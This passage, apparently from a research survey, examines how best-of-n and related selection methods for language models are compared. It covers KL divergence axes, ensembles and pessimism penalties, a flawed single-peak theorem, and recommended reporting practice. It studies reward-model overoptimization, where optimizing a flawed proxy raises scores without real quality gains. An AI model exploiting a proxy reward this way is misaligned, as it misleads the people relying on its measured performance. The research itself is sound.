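Coste and colleagues plotted their ensembles against KL divergence calculated from n. Plotting them against n instead would have changed the spacing of the points but not the order of the curves at each point.

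No rule that picks one of n candidates can have a larger KL divergence than the formula gives. If a group of responses has total base probability p, at least one of them appears in a batch of n with probability 1 − (1 − p)^n, and no rule can return a response from the group more often than that. Plain best-of-n reaches this limit for the top-scoring responses at every value of p. A rule that sometimes picks a lower-scoring response spreads its choices more widely, so its KL divergence is smaller.

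Aminian, Shenfeld and colleagues (2025) explain in *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* that the KL divergence of soft best-of-n depends on both n and the strength setting s. When s = 0, the divergence is zero however many responses the method draws. Best-of-Poisson differs less from plain best-of-n, with a divergence of 1.78 nats when it draws 16 responses on average, compared with 1.84 nats for plain best-of-n with n = 16.

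### A ranking that reverses

In the 5% example, the top-scoring 5% of responses are worthless. A deliberately poor rule returns the highest-scoring response half the time and a random one otherwise. At n = 16, average true quality is 0.39 for plain best-of-n and 0.45 for a random response, so the half-random rule averages 0.42. On a chart with n on the horizontal axis, it therefore beats plain best-of-n at n = 16.

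Its density at percentile u is 0.5 + 8u^15, which gives a KL divergence of about 0.50 nats. At n = 3, plain best-of-n has a KL divergence of 0.43 nats and a quality of 0.61. Plain best-of-n therefore looks much better on a chart that plots quality against KL divergence.

The KL chart is the better guide here. Someone with 16 responses could discard 12 at random and run plain best-of-4 on the rest, for a quality of 0.62. The half-random rule never exceeds 0.54 at any batch size. It beats plain best-of-n at n = 16 only because 16 is a bad choice of n for plain best-of-n. Comparing the two methods' peak quality can reveal this, because the height of a peak doesn't depend on the horizontal axis.

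The table repeats the comparison for other rules from the earlier sections. The last column gives plain best-of-n at the n whose KL divergence is closest to the rule's.

| Rule | True quality | KL divergence (nats) | Plain best-of-n, same n | Plain best-of-n, similar KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-random, n = 16 | 0.42 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.61 (n = 3) |
| Second-highest score, n = 16 | 0.70 | 1.29 | 0.39 | 0.54 (n = 9) |
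| Soft best-of-n, s = 4.5, very large n | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0 | 0.62 (n = 4) |
| InferenceTimePessimism, b = 0.125, very large n | 0.65 | 0.89 | 0 | 0.60 (n = 6) |

The ranking of soft best-of-n and plain best-of-n also reverses, though the margin at similar KL divergence is small. InferenceTimePessimism and the second-highest rule beat plain best-of-n in both comparisons because their quality is higher than plain best-of-n can reach in this example.

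Changing the axis also changes what robustness looks like. On a chart against n, soft best-of-n and InferenceTimePessimism plateau in a long flat line while plain best-of-n falls. But with fixed settings, the KL divergence of these two methods levels off too, so on a KL chart the flat line shrinks to a cluster of points near 0.57 or 0.89 nats, with no delayed decline. Both charts are correct. The chart against n shows that drawing too many responses will do no harm, and the KL chart shows that the methods avoid the decline by staying close to the base policy.

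Matching KL divergence can also favour the wrong rule. Suppose a rule keeps drawing until it has four responses with an even number of words, then returns the one with the highest proxy score. If word count is unrelated to quality or score, the result has the same quality as plain best-of-4, 0.62. But excluding half of all possible responses adds log 2 to the KL divergence, bringing it to 1.33 nats. Plain best-of-9 has about the same KL divergence, 1.31 nats, but its quality has dropped to 0.54. The KL chart would therefore make the even-number rule appear to delay the decline, even though the word-count restriction has no effect on quality.

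### Other ways to measure the distance

KL divergence is only one measure of how far a distribution has moved. Mroueh derives upper bounds for several others, again from the density n·u^(n−1).

| Measure | Upper bound for best-of-n | n = 4 | n = 16 | n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL divergence | log n − (n − 1)/n | 0.64 | 1.84 | 5.91 |
| KL divergence with the two distributions swapped | n − 1 − log n | 1.61 | 12.2 | 992 |
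| Chi-squared divergence | (n − 1)²/(2n − 1) | 1.29 | 7.26 | 499 |
| Total variation | n^(−1/(n−1)) − n^(−n/(n−1)) | 0.47 | 0.78 | 0.99 |
| Hellinger distance | 2(√n − 1)²/(n + 1) | 0.40 | 1.06 | 1.87 |

Every bound rises with n, so the choice of bound can't change how two rules rank if both pick the highest-scoring response. It does change the shape of the curve. Total variation is the largest difference between the probabilities the two distributions assign to any set of responses. It can't exceed 1, so plotting against it squeezes everything from n = 16 to infinity into the last fifth of the axis, and even a slow decline looks abrupt. Chi-squared divergence grows roughly as n/2, so plotting against it stretches the decline out.

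For rules that choose partly at random, the choice of distance measure affects which n puts plain best-of-n equally far from the base policy. The half-random rule at n = 16 is about as far from the base policy as best-of-3 under KL divergence and total variation, but about as far as best-of-5 under chi-squared divergence. It does worse than plain best-of-n in each of these comparisons. If two rules were closer in quality, the choice of measure could decide which one looks better.

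Chi-squared divergence has a more direct connection to the proxy's errors. If the proxy's root-mean-square error on random responses is ε, its average error on the selected responses can't exceed

ε × √(1 + chi-squared divergence)

This is 2.9 times ε for best-of-16 and 22 times ε for best-of-1,000. The growth with √n matches the worst-case loss that Huang and colleagues derived.

KL divergence gives no such guarantee. If a training method raises the probability of one response from one in a million to one in a thousand, the KL divergence is only about 0.006 nats. But if the proxy overrates that response by 10,000 points, the average proxy score rises by about 10 without any gain in quality. *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* proves more generally that when the proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, a policy can get an arbitrarily high proxy score under a KL penalty and still be no more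 useful than the policy it started from. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) likewise argues that a KL penalty is not enough to prevent overoptimization when a model learns from stored preference data, and uses a chi-squared penalty instead.

Best-of-n can't single out one response in this way, because drawing n candidates can make a response at most n times as likely. A small KL divergence is therefore more reassuring for best-of-n than for a trained model.

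### Best-of-n against reinforcement learning

The choice of axis matters most when one method trains the model. Gao and colleagues found that the gold score rose and fell at far higher KL divergence with reinforcement learning than with best-of-n. The book *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes the same gap and adds that the amount of KL divergence differs between training methods.

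Gao and colleagues attribute the gap to how the two methods search. Best-of-n stays close to the base policy, and its KL divergence grows only with the logarithm of n. In reinforcement learning, each step changes the model from the previous step, and without a penalty the KL divergence grows roughly with the square of the number of steps. Some of those changes may have nothing to do with the score, like the even-number restriction above. Reinforcement learning therefore seems to delay the decline on a KL chart, even if it exploits the proxy just as much.

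The researchers advise against using KL divergence to compare the amount of optimization between methods. Some changes to a model can increase KL divergence without affecting the proxy or gold score, and a small, targeted change can greatly alter its behaviour while adding very little KL divergence. They still consider it a good scale within a single method, because the trends within each method were clean.

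Mroueh's results help explain why best-of-n looks so efficient on these charts. If proxy scores are normally distributed, no method can raise the average score by more than √(2 × KL divergence) standard deviations. Best-of-16 gains 1.77 of a possible 1.92, and best-of-1,000 gains 3.24 of a possible 3.44. Other methods therefore have little room to do better on a chart of proxy score against KL divergence, but this limit does not show which method loses less true quality.

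The limit also applies to the average score, and the result depends on how the scores are distributed. *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025) gives an example with three possible responses, the best of which is much better than the others but has a probability of 5%. Plain best-of-n fell well short of the highest score possible for its KL divergence until n was about 50, while soft best-of-n came close to it throughout. The score in that example has no errors, so the example can't show which method is more robust to a flawed proxy.

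In Gao and colleagues' experiment, best-of-n and reinforcement learning still differed somewhat when gold score was plotted against proxy score instead of KL divergence. Reinforcement learning at first had a lower gold score than best-of-n at the same proxy score, but it later reached a higher peak. Best-of-n was therefore ahead under light optimization on both plots, and reinforcement learning's higher peak would appear whatever was on the horizontal axis.

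Their test of a KL penalty shows more clearly how the choice of axis can affect a comparison. At a given KL divergence, reinforcement learning with the penalty reached a higher proxy score but no measurably different gold score. The gold curves with and without the penalty are therefore the same when plotted against KL divergence, but they must separate when plotted against proxy score. Training with the penalty reaches a given proxy score at a smaller KL divergence, so its gold score there is lower before the peak and higher after it. The researchers caution that the result may depend heavily on the training settings.

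The comparison also depends on which distribution KL divergence is measured from. Coste and colleagues used truncation only for best-of-n, so zero on their KL axis referred to a different distribution for each method. The gap between these distributions can be large. In the earlier example of truncation with 100-word responses, the truncated model is already 5.1 nats from the untruncated one, about as far as best-of-460 would move it.

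### What n, compute and proxy score hold equal

The number of responses is the easiest quantity to record and the one the user chooses. It is a fair measure of effort when every method draws a fixed batch and scores each response once. Beirami and colleagues analyse a method called rewind-and-repeat, which instead keeps generating until a response reaches a score threshold. If a share w of responses reaches the threshold, the method draws 1/w responses on average and its KL divergence is log(1/w).

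The table compares it with best-of-16. Win rates against a random response are based on the proxy score, and true quality again comes from the 5% example.

| What the methods have in common | Rewind-and-repeat: win rate | Best-of-16: win rate | Rewind-and-repeat: true quality | Best-of-16: true quality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An average of 16 responses | 97% | 94% | 0.19 | 0.39 |
| A KL divergence of 1.84 nats | 92% | 94% | 0.61 | 0.39 |

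Judged by proxy score, rewind-and-repeat is better for the same number of responses and best-of-n is better for the same KL divergence, as Beirami and colleagues also conclude. Both results reverse when the methods are judged by true quality. With the same number of responses, rewind-and-repeat picks from the worthless top 5% in 80% of cases, compared with 56% for best-of-16. At the same KL divergence, it does so in only 31% of cases because its threshold is lower.

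Counting responses also leaves out the compute used to score them. Coste and colleagues' base policy had 1.4 billion parameters, and their largest proxies had 1.3 billion. If compute is proportional to parameters, writing a response and scoring it once takes 2.7 units, while writing it and scoring it with five proxies takes 7.9. The compute used for 12,500 responses with a five-proxy ensemble would therefore cover about 36,600 responses with a single proxy. With the 44-million-parameter proxies, it would cover only about 14,000.

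Those extra responses would narrow the ensemble's lead if plain best-of-n received them before the peak. Past the peak, they would widen the lead by lowering the quality of plain best-of-n further.

Whether best-of-n or reinforcement learning takes less compute depends on the amount of optimization. OpenAI reports that in settings such as summarization, reinforcement learning typically reached a KL divergence of about 10 nats before true quality began to fall. Best-of-n would need about 60,000 responses to every prompt to reach the same divergence, while a trained model generates one. For a small amount of optimization, best-of-n avoids the compute needed for training.

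Plotting against the proxy score has the advantage that changes unrelated to selection don't affect it. On that axis, the even-number rule coincides exactly with plain best-of-4, as it should. The half-random rule at n = 16 has an average proxy percentile of 0.72, between those of plain best-of-2 and best-of-3. Its true quality is 0.42, clearly worse than their 0.57 and 0.61.

But methods that use different scores don't share a proxy axis. An ensemble's minimum is lower than its mean, and caution subtracts a penalty, so equal scores don't mean equal amounts of selection. An experimenter could score every method's selections with one proxy. A method that avoids responses overrated by that proxy would then appear further to the left, so it would be compared with plain best-of-n at a smaller n, which may not yet have begun to decline.

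## What would a fair comparison of selection methods have to report?

A fair comparison has to show whether a new selection method beats plain best-of-n with a well-chosen n. Published comparisons often use an easier test. They run plain best-of-n at the largest n available, where selecting by a weak proxy may have badly lowered the true quality of the chosen answers. They also tend to choose the new method's settings using the same gold scores used to evaluate it.

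### Summaries that disagree

Researchers usually reduce a curve of quality against n to a few numbers, such as its peak height, the n where it peaks, its score at the largest n, or its drop from the peak to the end. They can also use the area under the curve, or divide that area by the width of the chart to get the average height. These numbers can rank the same methods differently.

In the GSM8K results in *From Curiosity to Caution*, for example, accuracy fell by only 1.0 percentage point between its peak and n = 512 with the penalty alone, compared with 1.5 points with score plus penalty and 7.7 with plain best-of-n. The penalty alone is the most robust by this measure. But score plus penalty was more accurate both at its peak (82.6% against 81.3%) and at n = 512 (81.1% against 80.3%), so a user has no reason to prefer the penalty alone.

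Ranking the methods by drop doesn't give a stable order either. In the paper's separate run with different penalty weights, the penalty alone dropped by 1.5 points, and the combination with a weight of 0.8 dropped by 1.1. The combination was still ahead at the peak and at n = 512. A drop is the difference between two noisy measurements, so half a point is too little to separate two methods.

A method's drop can also be smaller because its peak is lower. The version of the penalty that uses a random network, applied without the proxy score, dropped by 4.1 points, compared with 7.7 for plain best-of-n in the same run. Its peak was 1.9 points lower, which accounts for just over half of the difference.

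The table compares the summaries for four simple rules in the 5% example, for n from 1 to 32. One rule is plain best-of-n restricted to the first four candidates.

| Rule | Peak height | Peak n | Quality at n = 32 | Drop | Average over every n from 1 to 32 | Average over n = 1, 2, 4, 8, 16, 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random response | 0.45 | None | 0.45 | 0 | 0.45 | 0.45 |
| Plain best-of-n | 0.62 | 4 | 0.18 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.46 |
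| Plain best-of-n, first four candidates only | 0.62 | 4, then flat | 0.62 | 0 | 0.61 | 0.58 |
| Second-highest score | 0.73 | 10 | 0.47 | 0.26 | 0.62 | 0.54 |

The second-highest rule has the best peak, the four-candidate rule has the best score at n = 32, and picking at random has no drop. The averages depend on how the experimenter spaces the values of n. If every n counts equally, the second-highest rule has a slightly higher average than the four-candidate rule, and a random response has a higher average than plain best-of-n. Both orders reverse if n doubles at each step, as on a logarithmic axis.

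Peak n is the easiest summary to improve without selecting better responses. A rule that discards half of each batch at random and then runs plain best-of-n moves the peak from n = 4 to n = 8. The decline starts later, but the peak is no higher and takes twice as many responses to reach.

Peak height is the most useful single number for someone who can choose n. However, a measured peak tends to overstate the true one because it is the highest of many noisy points, another instance of the winner's curse. An experimenter can avoid this bias by choosing n on half of the prompts and measuring quality at that n on the other half.

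### Plain best-of-n, stopped at its peak

The four-candidate rule in the table is the natural baseline for any robust method. Its quality stays at 0.62 however many responses the user generates, so its curve is flat, but it cannot detect overrated responses. A flat curve alone therefore doesn't show that a method can distinguish good responses from bad ones.

The baseline needs gold scores to find the peak, but most of the robust methods also need them to choose their settings. A rough estimate of the peak is also enough for the baseline. In the 5% example, any n from 2 to 8 gives a quality within 0.06 of the maximum, so even a twofold error in n lowers quality only slightly.

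In Khalaf and colleagues' experiment with trained proxies, soft best-of-n matches this baseline but does not beat it. In their simulated test, it did 10% better than plain best-of-n, but plain best-of-n had already passed its peak.

Huang and colleagues themselves report that InferenceTimePessimism also roughly matches it. Its advantage is that a user with a suitable setting can keep increasing n safely. This helps when the user can't control batch size, but it doesn't improve the best available quality.

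Caution's results are mixed. The table shows its accuracy minus the peak accuracy of plain best-of-n, in percentage points.

| Dataset | Score and penalty, own peak | Score and penalty, n = 512 | Penalty only, own peak | Penalty only, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | +3.3 | +1.8 | +2.0 | +1.0 |
| MATH-500 | +0.8 | −1.4 | +2.1 | +0.4 |
| BIG-Bench Hard | +1.2 | −6.3 | +5.6 | +4.8 |

On GSM8K, score plus penalty at n = 512 still beats plain best-of-n stopped at its peak, but on the other two datasets it does worse. Comparing each method at its own peak is more favorable to caution, but its users would then also have to find the right n. The penalty alone comes out ahead on all three datasets, and clearly so on BIG-Bench Hard.

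Coste and colleagues measured the gains from ensembles at n = 12,500, so those gains include whatever the single proxies had lost since their peaks. Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment is better evidence for ensembles, because they beat single proxies in a range, up to n = 64, where the single proxies showed no decline. However, each ensemble used several proxies, while the baseline used one.

### Tuning on the gold score

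HedgeTune needs true scores by design. Khalaf and colleagues call this a one-time calibration and suggest getting the scores from a language-model judge or from a reward model too expensive for everyday use. In their slides for the NeurIPS conference, they report that the approach also works on the question-answering benchmarks MMLU-Pro and GPQA, with proxies of up to 8 billion parameters.

*Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026) uses gold scores in a similar way. Its method combines language models and reward models in a weighted ensemble and sets the weights with a few gold or verifiable samples. The calibrated ensemble outperformed best-of-n with various reward models and kept improving as the number of responses grew.

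Tuning on gold scores is acceptable, but every method should get the same amount of gold-scored data. An experimenter with 200 gold-scored prompts could use them to set the ensemble weights, to choose s for soft best-of-n, or to choose n for plain best-of-n. If only the new method gets these prompts, the comparison measures the combined value of the labels and the method.

Reusing the tuning prompts for the final measurement makes the chosen setting look better than it is. If an experimenter tries ten equally good settings whose measured scores have independent errors, the best score will be too high by 1.54 standard errors on average, as in the earlier example with ten worthless options. The exaggeration is smaller when the settings are applied to the same responses, because their errors are then correlated. With a correlation of 0.9, it is about 0.49 standard errors, or about 0.05 in gold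 score for 100 prompts and gold scores with a standard deviation of 1.

This bias probably had little effect on Coste and colleagues' results for the variance penalty, even though they show the λ that performed best. They used 1,000 prompts, and the minimum, which has no setting to tune, did almost as well.

A more serious problem is that the best setting may change with the prompts. The next table shows how settings that suit the 5% example perform on prompts where 1% or 20% of responses are worthless. For all other responses, true quality still equals the proxy percentile. InferenceTimePessimism uses a very large batch.

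| Share of worthless responses | Random response | Plain best-of-4 | Plain best-of-n, retuned n | InferenceTimePessimism, b = 0.125 | InferenceTimePessimism, retuned b |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.49 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| 5% | 0.45 | 0.62 | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| 20% | 0.32 | 0.26 | 0.34 | 0.25 | 0.34 |

On the prompts with 20% worthless responses, both old settings do worse than picking at random, and InferenceTimePessimism loses its small lead. An experimenter who retuned both methods for each set of prompts would see neither problem. Khalaf and colleagues similarly report the setting that worked best for each proxy in their experiment with trained proxies. Their results show what soft best-of-n can achieve with the right s, which may be more than a user gets by tuning s on one set of prompts and applying it to another.

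Changing the gold scorer can be just as damaging. In the earlier example where a lenient scorer gives the worthless responses 0.8 instead of 0, an experimenter who tuned n with that scorer would choose n ≈ 14. True quality there is 0.43, compared with 0.45 for a random response and 0.62 at n = 4. So if a judge supplies the calibration scores, the result should be measured with a different gold scorer.

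### Can the curve have more than one peak?

Stopping at the first peak is safe only if no later peak is higher. Khalaf and colleagues' theorem that the curve turns at most once would rule out a later peak, but it is too broad, as the opening section showed.

Suppose true quality is 1 for responses between the 50th and 90th percentiles of the proxy score and for those above the 99.9th, and 0 for all others. The expected quality of best-of-n is then

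0.9^n − 0.5^n + 1 − 0.999^n

The curve rises to about 0.61 at n = 3, falls to 0.05 near n = 45, and climbs back to 0.63 at n = 1,000. It turns twice even though true quality is bounded and never negative.

The mistake is in a single step of the proof. If r(u) is true quality at percentile u, a small increase in n changes expected quality at the rate

∫₀¹ r(u) × (1/n + ln u) × n·u^(n−1) du

The factor 1/n + ln u is negative below the percentile e^(−1/n) and positive above it. Increasing n therefore shifts weight from responses below that percentile to responses above it. The proof then uses Samuel Karlin's theorem that, for weights such as n·u^(n−1), the weighted average of a function can't change sign more often as n varies than the function does as u varies.

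Karlin's theorem requires a function that stays the same as n varies, but r(u) × (1/n + ln u) changes with n. It changes sign at the 72nd percentile when n = 3, the 98th when n = 45, and the 99.9th when n = 1,000. In the counterexample, the good responses between the 50th and 90th percentiles gain weight as n grows, then lose it once the sign change has moved past them. The good responses above the 99.9th percentile become likely winners only at much larger n.

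For best-of-n, integration by parts repairs the argument. With r′(u) as the slope of true quality, the same rate of change equals

∫₀¹ r′(u) × (−ln u) × u^n du

Now only u^n depends on n, so Karlin's theorem applies. The factor −ln u is never negative, so expected quality can't change direction more often than r(u) does. The theorem therefore needs the extra condition that r(u) changes direction at most once. In the counterexample, r(u) rises, falls and rises again, so expected quality can change direction twice.

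Averaging over prompts can break this condition even if every prompt satisfies it. Suppose the good responses lie between the 50th and 90th percentiles on half of the prompts, and above the 99.9th percentile on the other half. Each group's curve turns at most once, but the average of the two curves is exactly half the curve in the counterexample, so it turns twice.

A corollary in the same paper is also too broad. Under the corollary, the shape of the curve follows from the slope of r(u) at the lowest and highest percentiles. In the 5% example, the slope is positive at the bottom and zero at the top, so the corollary implies steady improvement, but quality falls after n = 4.

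HedgeTune relies on the quality curve having a single turning point. In the counterexample, its equation for plain best-of-n has solutions near 3.2 and 44.6, and the second is the worst n on the curve. A bisection search between n = 1 and n = 1,000 would find neither, because quality is rising at both ends of that range. Calculating the whole curve and taking the highest point is safer, and it takes little compute once the responses have proxy and gold scores. Khalaf and colleagues mention ordinary search over settings as an alternative.

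Khalaf and colleagues do not correct the theorem in their conference slides. They state that expected true quality has at most one turning point whenever a stronger setting makes higher proxy scores more likely, and they place no condition on true quality. Slides often simplify, so this is only weak evidence about the paper's final wording. The counterexample applies to the claim in either form.

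True quality may rarely change direction twice in practice as n grows, but an experimenter who sees it peak and start to fall can't assume that it will keep falling at larger n.

### What to report

A comparison of selection methods should include:

- The full curve for every method, from n = 1 to the largest n tested. The summaries can disagree, and readers can calculate whichever one suits their purpose from the curve.
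- The quality of plain best-of-n at its peak, as a horizontal line on the same chart. A method that only reaches the line protects users from drawing too many responses, while a method that rises above it makes better choices.
- The number of settings tried for each method and the number of gold scores used to choose among them, including the choice of n for plain best-of-n. Otherwise a new method may win because it had more tuning.
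- Results on new prompts with every setting fixed in advance, and at least one result under a gold scorer that played no part in the tuning. These are the conditions a user will face.
- The cost of each method in responses and scoring compute. Five proxies may beat one for the same n and lose for the same budget.
- The difference between methods at each n, with error bars from resampling prompts. Many of the published differences are only a few percentage points.
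- The win rate as well as the average gold score, where the gold scorer allows both. A method can win most comparisons and still have a lower average because of rare, severe errors.
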